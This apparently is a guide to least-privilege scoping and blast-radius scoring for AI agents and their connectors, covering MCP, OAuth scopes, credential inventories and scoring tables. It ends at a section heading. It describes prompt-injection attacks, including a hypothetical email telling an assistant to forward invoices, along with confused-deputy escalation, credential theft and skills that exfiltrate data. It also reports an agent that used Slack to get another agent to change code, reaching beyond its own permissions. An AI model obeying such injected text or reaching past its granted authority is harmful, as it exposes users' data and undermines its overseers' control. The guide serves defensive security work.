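# Least-privilege scoping and blast-radius scoring for AI agents and their connectors

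## What a connector lets an agent do

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. To answer customers, compile sales figures or change code, the agent uses connectors, which are software links that let it read from or act on other systems, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Someone has to decide how much of a system each connector can access, and many can access far more than the job needs, because broad access is quicker to set up and rarely causes an error message.

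Least-privilege scoping cuts an agent's permissions to those its job needs. Blast-radius scoring ranks workflows by the damage each could do, so that an organization knows which workflow's permissions to cut first. A workflow is one recurring job that an agent does, together with the connectors and credentials it uses. Both practices depend on knowing where a request can be refused between a person's instruction and a change in somebody's data.

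### One request, step by step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the ordinary example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent calls tools in a loop to search the mail, retrieve some messages and write to local storage.

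Suppose the connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other systems. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's development kits above 400 million a month and describes MCP as the industry standard. Anthropic created MCP, and downloads don't measure how many agents use it, but the protocol is common enough that its terms are worth learning. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that the user runs the host. Inside the host, each client exchanges messages with exactly one server, which offers the tools of a system, here the mailbox. The client and server together make up the connector.

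1. The client asks the server for its tools and gets back their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so access can narrow already at this point.
2. The model reads the user's instruction together with the tool list and produces a structured call: the name of the mail-search tool and the words to search for. This settles what the agent will attempt. It authorizes nothing.
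3. The host receives the call and can block it or put it to the user for approval. A rule, classifier or approval prompt that decides on an agent's action at the moment of the attempt is a policy check. The protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require this.
4. The client sends the call to the server with a token, the credential that carries the user's permission. The rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) require a token on every web request and require the server to confirm that the token is valid and meant for that server. The same rules make authorization as a whole optional. A server that runs as a local process on the user's machine takes its credentials from the environment instead, which in practice means whatever keys and settings the machine makes available to it.
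5. If the server is only a go-between, it contacts the mail system under a second credential, because the protocol forbids it to pass the client's token along. The mail system compares that second credential with its own permissions and returns either the messages or an error.
6. The host hands the result to the model, which picks the next tool.

The mail system's own permission check matters most. An approval prompt can fail to appear, and a tool missing from one server's list may have an equivalent on another, but a mail system that enforces its permissions will not return a message that the credential does not cover. In its guidance on agent identity, Microsoft accordingly asks downstream services to check roles and scope again on each call. Without that repeated check, the weakest point is any service that relies on an earlier one to have checked already.

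Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, trace the difficulty to the number of parties involved. The person who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that carries out the request may all be separate. They also distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. The distinction matters when reading an access log, because a caller with a valid token may still lack authorization for the action.

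### Consent, scopes, keys and service accounts

Connectors to mail, files and calendars commonly get their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application sends the user's browser to an authorization server with a list of scopes, which are named limits on what the application may do, such as reading one calendar. The user sees the list on a consent screen and approves it, which is called the grant. The authorization server then sends back a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The application often also gets a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again, so one approval can give it access for months. Access that stays in force between tasks is called standing access.

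An administrator can't grant an agent a narrower scope than the service offers. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a support agent that issues small goodwill refunds. The billing system has only one scope for changes, "billing:write", so the agent can also refund any amount, alter any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. If a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, nothing in the access layer stops the agent from issuing it. Auth0 sells authorization software and invented the case, but the mechanism is realistic. The consent screen would have described the scope accurately, and the administrator would have had no narrower scope to choose.

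An API key is simpler and usually cruder. It is a long secret string that a service issues to a program, and any program that presents it gets whatever access the key carries. There is typically no consent screen, and many keys stay valid until somebody revokes them. Developers often put keys in an agent's configuration or environment variables, and Auth0 points out that a compromise of the agent's process, logs or memory then exposes them. Rotation (replacing the key on a schedule) helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can do a lot of harm before the next change.

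A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. An administrator assigns it roles, much as for an employee, and the program may log in with a key or a short-lived token. Service accounts came into use with software that does the same thing on every run, such as a nightly backup, so a reviewer could predict every call by reading the code. An agent, by contrast, can make different sequences of calls on two runs over the same data. Auth0 acknowledges that session tokens, service accounts and OAuth scopes can all work well for agents if they are strictly scoped. Problems arise when people use them for agents the same way they used them for predictable programs.

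Any of these credentials may carry a full-access grant, which covers all or nearly all of a system's data and operations. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the amount of access from the type of credential. For example, an OAuth token with every scope a service offers allows more access than an API key that can read only one table.

### Whose access the agent uses

The same agent with the same tools can reach very different data depending on whose permissions stand behind its calls.

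An agent often acts with a token granted by a user, so it can reach at most what that user can reach, and less if the token's scopes are narrow. A considerable advantage is that the target system's existing access rules still apply, so two colleagues who ask the agent the same question each get an answer from their own files. The drawback is that people hold many permissions they seldom use. A salesperson may be able to delete customer records but use judgement and never do it. An agent that inherits all of the salesperson's scopes holds that permission during every task, including those unrelated to customer records.

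Other agents run under their builder's credentials. For example, an employee might connect an agent to a shared drive with a personal login or key, then publish the agent for the whole team. Every colleague who uses it then reads the drive with the builder's permissions. If the builder can open the salary folder, a colleague who can't may be able to get its contents by asking the agent, and the drive's log will record the access under the builder's name. A builder can easily set this up by accident, and the consent screen doesn't show the problem because the builder did consent.

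An agent can also have its own identity, which is a dedicated account with its own roles. Microsoft recommends this, along with a named human owner and a written purpose for each agent. Administrators can then see the agent's permissions in one place, tell its actions apart from a person's and shut it off without locking anybody out. But a separate account does not by itself solve the problem of the salary folder. Anyone who can instruct the agent can use its permissions, so either the agent must have no access that its least trusted user should not have, or some component must also check the requester's rights.

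Agents commonly act under both their own identity and a user's delegated access, and Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent uses one, the other or both. Teams tend to discover the problem after an incident, when they can see from the logs which tool ran but can't establish who authorized it.

A reviewer needs to establish the agent's effective authority, which is everything the agent can cause to happen, including through inherited credentials and other tools. This may be more than its settings page shows. For example, a coding assistant's settings may list a tool for editing files and a tool for running commands. If the machine also holds a key to the production database, the agent can reach the database through the command tool, even though no database connector is listed.

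### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under the sixth, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

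Another of the eight principles explains why excess access lasts so long. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access by default and allow only what somebody had explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake that allows too much may go unnoticed in normal use. Over-privilege, the part of an agent's effective authority that its job does not need, can go unnoticed in the same way because the agent still gets the job done and no one complains.

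Least privilege requires knowing what a job needs, which is harder to determine in advance for an agent than for older software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app generally has a single purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether each one is necessary. An agent has only a task described in ordinary language, and the task changes. In their example, a developer tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, and say that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written a policy allowing only those actions before the developer gave the instruction.

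The right permissions change when the developer then asks for a summary of issue 745, because the agent must now read the thread and doesn't need to write a comment. Wiping the agent's working memory and deriving new permissions is secure but discards useful context. Keeping the memory and adjusting the permissions preserves that context, but the memory now contains text from the issue page, which strangers may have written and which could influence the adjustment. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as an open research problem.

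Teams often grant an agent every permission that any task might require. In Microsoft's account, a team first gives an agent a broad read role because the initial use looks harmless. Later the agent also needs write access to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants more than it intended and moves on.

Predicting which permissions an agent will need is difficult, but how difficult depends on the agent. For a general assistant that may get any request, the needed permissions are nearly impossible to know in advance. A workflow that sorts the same kind of ticket every day is much more like the Android app. Its tasks vary, but within limits that its owner can write down. Most of its excess permissions fall outside those limits, so the owner can remove them without predicting the next task.

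### Three ways damage starts

The agent can make a mistake without any attacker being involved. It can misread an instruction, pick the wrong customer or "repair" a record that was correct. The $10,000 refund is an example of this kind of mistake if the customer was owed only a partial refund.

Somebody can also manipulate the agent. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Suppose one of the emails in the earlier search contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the three latest invoices to an outside address. The agent opens the email to summarize it. If it follows the instruction and its token allows sending mail, it forwards the invoices.

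Such text is hard to filter out because agents are supposed to act on some of what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design, and that an agent summarizing one issue may sensibly decide to read another on which it depends. An attack differs in where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the task, and agents are poor at judging where an instruction came from. The paper catalogues 11 real attacks and attributes several at least partly to a breach of least privilege, including data theft through Microsoft Copilot and Cursor. It finds a failure to control the flow of information in more of them. Narrower permissions would have helped with some of these attacks but left others possible.

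Prompt injection is a new form of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a company that rented out computer time. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to write the output there, and the billing information was lost.

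Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's token is in much the same position. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The attack does not require hidden text; a colleague can also exploit the builder's agent by asking it for the salary folder.

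The remaining cause is credential theft, in which an attacker copies the token or key and no longer needs the agent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification warns about tokens stored by clients and tokens cached or logged by servers. Approval prompts and filters in the host cannot stop the thief, who contacts the target system directly. The harm depends on how much the credential allows, how long it stays valid and how quickly someone revokes it. Keeping credentials out of the model's reach also helps, because injected instructions then cannot extract them from the model. Auth0 notes that many systems instead pass keys into the code that wraps each tool.

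Blast radius is the damage that could follow if an agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates it or steals its credentials, regardless of how likely that is. Two agents that can each delete every record in a customer database have the same blast radius in that database, even if one runs a fixed monthly clean-up and has never failed, while the other reads email from strangers all day and is far more likely to cause a loss. An owner deciding which agent to fix first should consider both possible damage and likelihood, but estimate them separately because likelihood is much harder to put a number on. A reviewer can assess possible damage by listing permissions and counting records, but can't easily estimate the chance that an attacker will find the right wording. Past performance is a weak guide to that chance because, as Christodorescu and colleagues argue, a safeguard that refuses 99% of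 unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

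## Listing what each agent can reach

Before cutting an agent's permissions, someone has to make an inventory of them. It has one row per workflow, and each row has three lists. The granted list holds the permissions that users and administrators approved. The effective list holds the agent's effective authority, which is everything it can cause to happen. The used list holds the agent's logged actions over some period.

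An agent's approved scope seldom matches what it can reach. An agent acting for a user can reach less if the user can't open everything the scope covers, and an agent that finds a stray access key can reach more.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats an agent's effective authority as a set of pairs, each an operation and a resource (such as "delete" and "customer table"). Over-privilege consists of the pairs in this set that the agent's job doesn't need. Reviewers often measure the unused pairs instead, because logs can show which pairs the agent used, but no report shows which ones it needs. The results differ whenever an agent uses a pair it doesn't need or needs one it hasn't used yet.

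| List | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Granted | Consent and application reports, such as app access control in the Google Workspace admin console, enterprise applications in Microsoft Entra, or connected apps in Salesforce; role assignments in each target system |
| Effective | Usually no single report. Combine group memberships, role definitions, tool-server settings and stored keys, then test the result |
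| Used | Audit logs of the target systems, such as Google Workspace audit logs, Microsoft Purview, AWS CloudTrail, the GitHub audit log or a database's query log |

The five steps are finding the agents and application consents, naming an owner and purpose for each agent, recording its credentials, working out what access each credential actually gives, and comparing the result with the logs.

### Finding the agents and naming their owners

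An organization can look for agents directly by checking the list of published agents in each agent-building product, the connector settings on developers' machines, and purchasing records. It can also check the systems that agents connect to, since each mail, file, customer and code system has its own list of applications and accounts with access. This second search can find agents that nobody registered, because they still needed a credential to reach the data.

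Some connectors, however, need no credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. This figure doesn't measure over-privilege, since a server offering only public information may not need a login. But connecting to an unauthenticated server leaves no consent record for an administrator to find, so the search has to include connector settings and network records. If the server uses its own credential to reach private data, anyone who can contact the server may be able to use that credential.

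On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, and keeping a trusted registry that ties each identity to its approved roles. Operators should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. Denying access is useful even if the registry is incomplete, because an unregistered agent stops working, which prompts someone to find out why.

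This registry records who the agents are and which roles they hold, but not everything those roles allow an agent to reach. The agencies ask operators to limit permissions to the minimum, log privilege changes and audit regularly for drift. That would be hard to do without an inventory of what each agent can reach, but the agencies don't set out how to make one. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency that co-wrote the guidance, describes its contents as recommendations. Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, writing for MeriTalk, nevertheless describes knowing exactly what an agent can reach, and revisiting that inventory, as the guidance's core instruction and a federal security requirement.

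The guidance on access goes further than least privilege. The agencies say that organizations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many customer-support agents would have trouble meeting the second condition, however narrow their permissions, because they have to read customer records.

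Each row then needs a named owner and a purpose specific enough to exclude unneeded permissions. "Helps the support team" could justify almost any permission, whereas "labels and routes new tickets" wouldn't justify permission to issue refunds. The security team usually can't settle this alone. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access vendor Immuta, says that he can assess risk but that the people who own a dataset often know better whether it suits a particular task. It therefore makes sense for both the workflow's owner and the data's owner to confirm the row.

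The row should also include the date it was last checked. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organization evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

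### Recording every credential

Scott says that in an audit he first wants to know which identity an agent operates under, and whether that identity is dedicated to the agent or based on a user's permissions. The answer determines whose access the reviewer has to examine in the next step. For each credential, the row should give:

- the account behind it and the person who approved it
- its type, scopes or roles, and expiry date
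- where it is stored
- which other agents or programs use it.

The inventory should not contain the secrets themselves, because that would make it a prime target for theft. It should note which keys are shared, because an administrator can't revoke one agent's access to a shared key without stopping the other agents that use it, and the logs may not distinguish between them.

Credentials kept by tool servers are easy to miss because they don't appear in the agent's settings. Some servers also reuse an approval after the first request. For example, a server might keep the authorization from an administrator's connection and apply it to a junior colleague's request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of MCP servers that confuse the identities of their callers, identifies this reuse as an important factor in server security. The three developers with the most servers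 also had the most vulnerable ones, about a third of their servers. A reviewer who finds the problem in one server should therefore check any others by the same developer.

A vendor may hold the credential instead. Kovalsky recounts that in August 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. They took data from more than 700 organizations and searched it for further credentials. To find this access, a customer would have had to check its list of connected applications in Salesforce, because the tokens weren't on its own machines.

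### From credentials to effective authority

To work out what a credential allows, the reviewer lists the roles assigned directly to the account behind it, then adds the roles that account inherits from groups, including nested groups. If the agent acts for a user through OAuth, the token's scopes then limit the result. The reviewer must also check whether these permissions let the agent gain others. The agent may be able to run commands on a machine, open a folder containing keys, instruct another agent or call a server that has its own account. Each of these adds permissions, which may in turn give access to more, so the reviewer repeats the process until no new permissions turn up.

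An agent inherits the permissions of every group it belongs to, so the list of what it can reach is longer than most owners expect. Suppose an administrator adds an agent's account to the "Support" group so that it can read tickets. If the group can also open the refund tool and an old export of customer data, the agent can open them too. If someone shares another folder with the group a year later, the agent gains access to that folder even though nobody changed the agent's account.

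If an agent runs with its builder's credentials, its row has to list what the builder can reach, no matter who is using the agent. The row goes out of date whenever the builder changes jobs or joins a project.

Access through another system is harder to see because the agent may have no permission on the system it ends up affecting. For example, a ticket system might automatically issue a refund whenever a ticket gets the label "refund approved". An agent that can only write labels can then cause refunds without a billing connector. The Five Eyes agencies give a hypothetical example with more steps, in which an organization adds a third-party scheduling component to a support-ticket agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing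 and refunds.

A list of what an agent can reach needs to include both its tools and the data they can act on. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub through an older type of personal token with the broad "repo" scope. It has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and each tool works on any repository open to the user. If the user can access 50 repositories, the token covers up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. Summarizing the open issues in one repository requires only two of them, both read-only.

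Surapani and colleagues propose that designers define least privilege at still finer levels, including the specific recipient, query or amount in a call, how much output goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. These details are useful to note in the row. If a connector returns a customer's entire record when the agent needs only a name and subscription plan, it exposes the remaining fields on every call, even when the agent asked about the right customer.

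The reviewer should also combine the connectors' capabilities before finishing the effective list. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools loaded gains their combined capabilities. Documenting each connector separately can hide this combined reach.

An agent's actual access can differ from its settings, so the inventory is worth testing. With the system owner's agreement, the reviewer can place a dummy file and a dummy record outside the agent's supposed limits, then use the agent's credential to try to open the file and change the record. If either attempt succeeds, the inventory is wrong. A refusal is weaker evidence because it rules out only the route the reviewer tried.

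### What the logs add, and what they miss

The used list should come from the target systems' logs where possible. An agent's own record may omit actions by its tools, which the Five Eyes agencies warn can operate outside the agent's monitoring. That record also does not include what a thief does with a copied token. The agencies advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

Even a good target log may not show who authorized an access or, as Scott adds, why the task needed it. A reviewer can partly fill this gap by matching the times in the target's log with the agent's record of user requests, if not too many requests ran at once.

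Some logs don't record all access by default. AWS CloudTrail, for example, records administrative changes, but it records reads of individual stored files only if an administrator turns that on. Many databases don't log ordinary queries unless somebody configures them to. An empty used list may therefore mean that logging was off. The reviewer can check by making a known request and looking for it in the log.

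The period the logs cover also matters. Suppose a finance agent needs an archive on one day a year, to close the accounts. A 90-day window chosen at random has about a one in four chance of including that day. If an administrator in October removes every permission unused in the previous 90 days, the job will fail at the end of December, when the people who understand it are probably on holiday. Thirteen months of logs would include the job, but many organizations don't keep them that long. The administrator should ask the agent's owner for a list of rare tasks, such as audits, year-end accounts and recovery from backup. The agent may still need some permissions that it hasn't used for years, although it may not need to hold them between tasks.

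The opposite mistake is to treat everything in the log as necessary. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agent skills, packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. One skill was described as tracking a user's work sessions locally and drawing a report. Its instructions also included sending the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and collecting network settings and command history for transmission. A reviewer who relied only on usage would keep the permissions for all of this because the agent had used them.

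Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the task still succeeds without it. An owner can apply the second criterion by removing a permission from a test copy of the workflow and running typical tasks. If they all succeed, the permission is a good candidate for removal, unless a task on the list of rare work needs it. The owner learns little this way about tasks they forgot to include.

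### How common over-privilege is

In one of the larger measurements from 2026, Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. Their software compared each skill's actions with its stated purpose and found 8,328 skills with suspicious actions. It then generated user tasks and checked whether the request authorized each action and whether the task still worked without it. These checks confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 skills, or 9.6% of the 68,312.

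The software had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 94.53% on 200 skills that the researchers labelled by hand. Half of those skills were over-privileged, so if the true share in the marketplaces is nearer one in ten, false alarms could make up more of the findings there. The 9.6% also covers only what skills did or directed an agent to do. It leaves out skills that ran with far too much access but never used it, so it doesn't show how many of an organization's agents hold excess permissions.

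*OAuthHub* (2026) comes closer to measuring permissions, though for ordinary apps. The researchers installed 62 apps from Google's Workspace marketplace and found that most requested arbitrary read and write access but needed only a small subset of the data. Google Drive apps often requested extensive write access when they needed to change only certain folders or file types. The researchers had no source code, so they inferred each app's needs from its description. They also picked apps for variety, so the result doesn't give a rate for the whole marketplace. The finding is still relevant to agents that get access through the same kind of consent.

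The best-known figures for MCP servers come from *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned the code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers, system functions such as running commands in 1,237, file functions in 613 and memory functions in 25. They conclude that these servers frequently operate with excessive privileges. The scan can't establish that, because it didn't compare the functions with what each server was for, and some servers, such as a connector to an online calendar, have to use the network.

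Popularity is no reason to leave a server out of an inventory. Li and colleagues report that servers with few stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity) account for most of the sensitive calls, and suggest that popular servers are more cautious. But the totals in their breakdown add up to exactly 2,562, so they must be counts of servers, and most servers have few stars. Recalculated as shares, the same numbers show that 45% of servers with 10 stars or fewer use system functions, compared with 68% of those with 101 to 1,000 stars, possibly because popular servers do more.

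Older studies of cloud accounts and automated software jobs found much higher rates, but they predate the widespread use of agents and measured something different. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 automated jobs that build, test and publish code on GitHub, and found that 99.8% had read and write access to the code repository. This was GitHub's default at the time, and the researchers considered read-only access to code enough for most such jobs, so the figure mostly shows how rarely people change a default. GitLab, a competing service, gave jobs no write access to its repositories by default, and developers had to add a key to get it.

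Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) says that cloud identities, meaning the accounts of both people and programs, used 1% of the permissions granted to them. The figure comes from more than 500 risk assessments, and Microsoft was selling a product to fix the problem when it published the report. The figure also depends heavily on how many permissions exist. Microsoft counted over 40,000, and more than half of the identities held all of them. Even an administrator who used 400 would have used only 1%. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, but that period can miss jobs that run only at year-end. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) gives 2% of 51,000 permissions, based on 2023 data from its customers. Neither percentage is a good estimate for an agent with four connectors.

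Kovalsky cites a May 2026 survey that gives some information about whether organizations have inventories at all. Of the 275 US federal IT and security leaders surveyed, 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI interactions that run through software interfaces. Kovalsky's employer, Netskope, which sells security products, sponsored the survey. Respondents rated their own visibility, and nobody checked whether the 24% could produce a correct list.

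None of these studies compares deployed agents' permissions with the jobs those agents do. They give good reason to expect excess access, particularly where a broad default or scope was the easiest choice, but an organization has to calculate the excess from its own rows.

### The support-triage agent's row

The example row describes a hypothetical support-triage agent that reads incoming customer tickets, labels them and sends them to the right team. Its owner has connected it to four systems.

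| System | Effective access at the start | What the job needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Administrator access to the whole database | Customer records for open tickets | All other records, and every administrator power |
| Shared drive | Write access to the whole drive | One folder of help articles | Every other folder, and changes to the articles |
| Mailbox | Can send mail | Nothing | All of it |
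| Ticket queue | Write access | Ticket labels and routing | All other changes to tickets |

The used list shouldn't determine what goes in the third column. If the agent has been emailing customers, the log will show heavy mailbox use, even though the owner's stated purpose doesn't include writing to customers. Either the purpose is out of date or the agent has taken on work nobody assigned it, and the owner has to decide which. The database needs a further check because an administrator can often create accounts, and any account the agent created would keep its access after someone cut the agent's own access. In the ticket queue, the owner should find out whether any label triggers an automatic action in another system, since the agent will keep its permission to write labels.

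## Scoring a workflow by reach, data and write permissions

An inventory shows what each agent can reach, and a blast-radius score helps decide whose permissions to cut first. The score combines three measures: the systems an agent can reach, the data it can reach in them, and the strongest operation it can perform on that data. All three should come from the effective list in the inventory. Combining them takes judgement, so the score gives an order of priority, not an estimate of financial loss.

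### The three measures

Reach covers every system the agent can affect, directly through its own credentials or indirectly through another agent, a server or an automatic rule. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorization in agents, describes methods that treat permissions as a graph and count every resource the agent can reach by following the graph's links.

A workflow can have indirect reach that nobody notices until an agent uses it, even if its permissions haven't changed. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. His team built an agent to help with security incidents that could read production logs, post in the chat service Slack and draft documents. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November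 2025 the team moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived, then used Slack to ask a second agent, which could change code, to write the fix. A person reviewed the change before it went into production, and no harm followed. The first agent couldn't change code itself, but its permission to post in Slack let it cause code changes, which the team learned only when a more capable model did so.

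An attacker could use the same route. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a confused-deputy attack, in which a message from one agent leads an agent with more privileges to do something the user never asked for.

Almost everything in a company is connected at least indirectly, so anyone scoring a workflow needs a rule for where indirect reach ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can affect before the next step requires a new authorization decision. In Clinton's case the human review was such a decision, so the blast radius would include the proposed code change but not the production system. This assumes that the human reviewer might refuse. If reviewers approve every change unread, the blast radius includes the production system too.

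The data measure has two parts, sensitivity and share. Sensitivity describes how much harm would follow if someone exposed or altered the data, and four steps are usually enough:

- 1 for public material
- 2 for internal material whose exposure would do limited harm
- 3 for confidential material, such as customer records or source code
- 4 for the most restricted material, such as unpublished accounts.

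The data's owner should choose the step. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a 1-to-10 impact score for agents in finance, which the head of the business line assigns and the chief risk officer countersigns.

Share is the proportion of a system's records that the agent can reach, from 0 to 1. An agent that can open 2,000 of 100,000 customer records has a share of 0.02. Share does not measure the number of records exposed, so it helps to write that number next to it. Access to all of a 200-person mailing list gives a share of 1, while access to half of a ten-million-customer database gives 0.5. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also uses two separate ratings for agent skills, one for the sensitivity of the data a skill can read or write and one for the number of users or downstream systems that a single attack could harm.

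The strongest operation is the most powerful thing the agent can do to the data, even if it rarely does it. Reading is the weakest. Writing includes creating, changing, deleting and sending. Administering means changing a system's settings or deciding who may do what. The measure is easy to fill in because many platforms already sort their permissions roughly this way. Parkinson and colleagues point to GitHub, whose repository roles run from Read to Admin in five steps, and to AWS, which labels every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management.

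### Marking actions that nobody can undo

The operation classes are coarse. Changing a ticket label and sending an email both count as writing, but a colleague can fix a wrong label in seconds, while nobody can reliably undo a sent email, a payment to a thief's account or the copying of a customer list.

One way to include this is to make irreversibility part of the score. *Bounded Agents* (2026) rates each resource from 0 to 1 on scope (how many people or systems an action affects), irreversibility and sensitivity, then combines the ratings:

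blast = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

A user's calendar entry gets ratings of 0.1 for scope, 0.2 for irreversibility and 0.1 for sensitivity, for a score of 0.14. A confidential team document with a version history gets 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, for a score of 0.40. An action that affects one user and ordinary data but can never be reversed gets 0.1, 1 and 0.1. It scores 0.46, only slightly more than the team document, because the low ratings for scope and sensitivity offset the highest possible rating for irreversibility.

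A separate yes-or-no mark next to the score avoids this. A permission gets the mark if misusing it could cause harm that the owner couldn't reverse in the time the business can tolerate, using only copies and tools that the agent couldn't also have damaged. The condition about copies is easy to overlook. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which an agent strayed from its intended path while holding a credential that worked for both the primary data and the recovery data, which the operator had thought of as separate.

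Read access to sensitive data also needs the mark, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so limiting how long an agent holds a permission may not prevent it. They would either forbid this kind of authority or require approval for each use. The mark therefore calls for one of these two treatments, whatever the score.

### Scoring three workflows

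A simple score multiplies the measures for each system and adds up the results:

score = sum over systems of (sensitivity × share × operation weight)

The operation weight is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. These weights follow an illustration by Parkinson and colleagues, in which each class has up to three times the weight of the class below. Nobody has measured them. Parkinson and colleagues designed them for a different purpose, to keep a running score of the extra permissions an agent holds during a task. They deliberately left confidentiality out of the weights, and they warn that their score is neither a probability of compromise nor an estimate of loss. The formula here accounts for confidentiality through the sensitivity rating.

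Three hypothetical workflows show how the scoring works. The support-triage agent has the access listed in its inventory row. A sales-report agent can write to the whole customer database and read the whole finance warehouse, a database that holds the company's accounts for analysis. A coding agent can read and write code in all 50 of the company's repositories.

| Workflow | System | Sensitivity | Share | Operation weight | Score |
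|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support triage | Customer database | 3 | 1 | 9 (administer) | 27 |
| | Shared drive | 3 | 1 | 3 (write) | 9 |
| | Mailbox | 2 | 1 | 3 (write) | 6 |
| | Ticket queue | 2 | 1 | 3 (write) | 6 |
| | **Total** | | | | **48** |
| Sales report | Customer database | 3 | 1 | 3 (write) | 9 |
| | Finance warehouse | 4 | 1 | 1 (read) | 4 |
| | **Total** | | | | **13** |
| Coding | 50 repositories | 3 | 1 | 3 (write) | 9 |
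| | **Total** | | | | **9** |

The share is 1 on every line because each connector came with access to the whole system. For the mailbox, it is 1 because the agent can send mail to any recipient. The totals exclude indirect reach. For example, if the support-triage agent's owner discovered that a ticket label triggers refunds, the billing system would need its own line.

The 50 repositories count as one system. If the reviewer gave each one its own line, the coding agent would score 450 and rank first, even though its access would be the same. When some repositories are more sensitive than others, the reviewer can split the line by each group's share, so the total reflects the sensitive code without depending on the number of repositories. With five repositories at sensitivity 4 and 45 at sensitivity 3, the line scores (4 × 0.1 × 3) + (3 × 0.9 × 3) = 9.3.

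Adding up the lines also treats each permission as if the agent held it alone, so the total leaves out the added danger of some combinations.

### Does the order depend on the weights?

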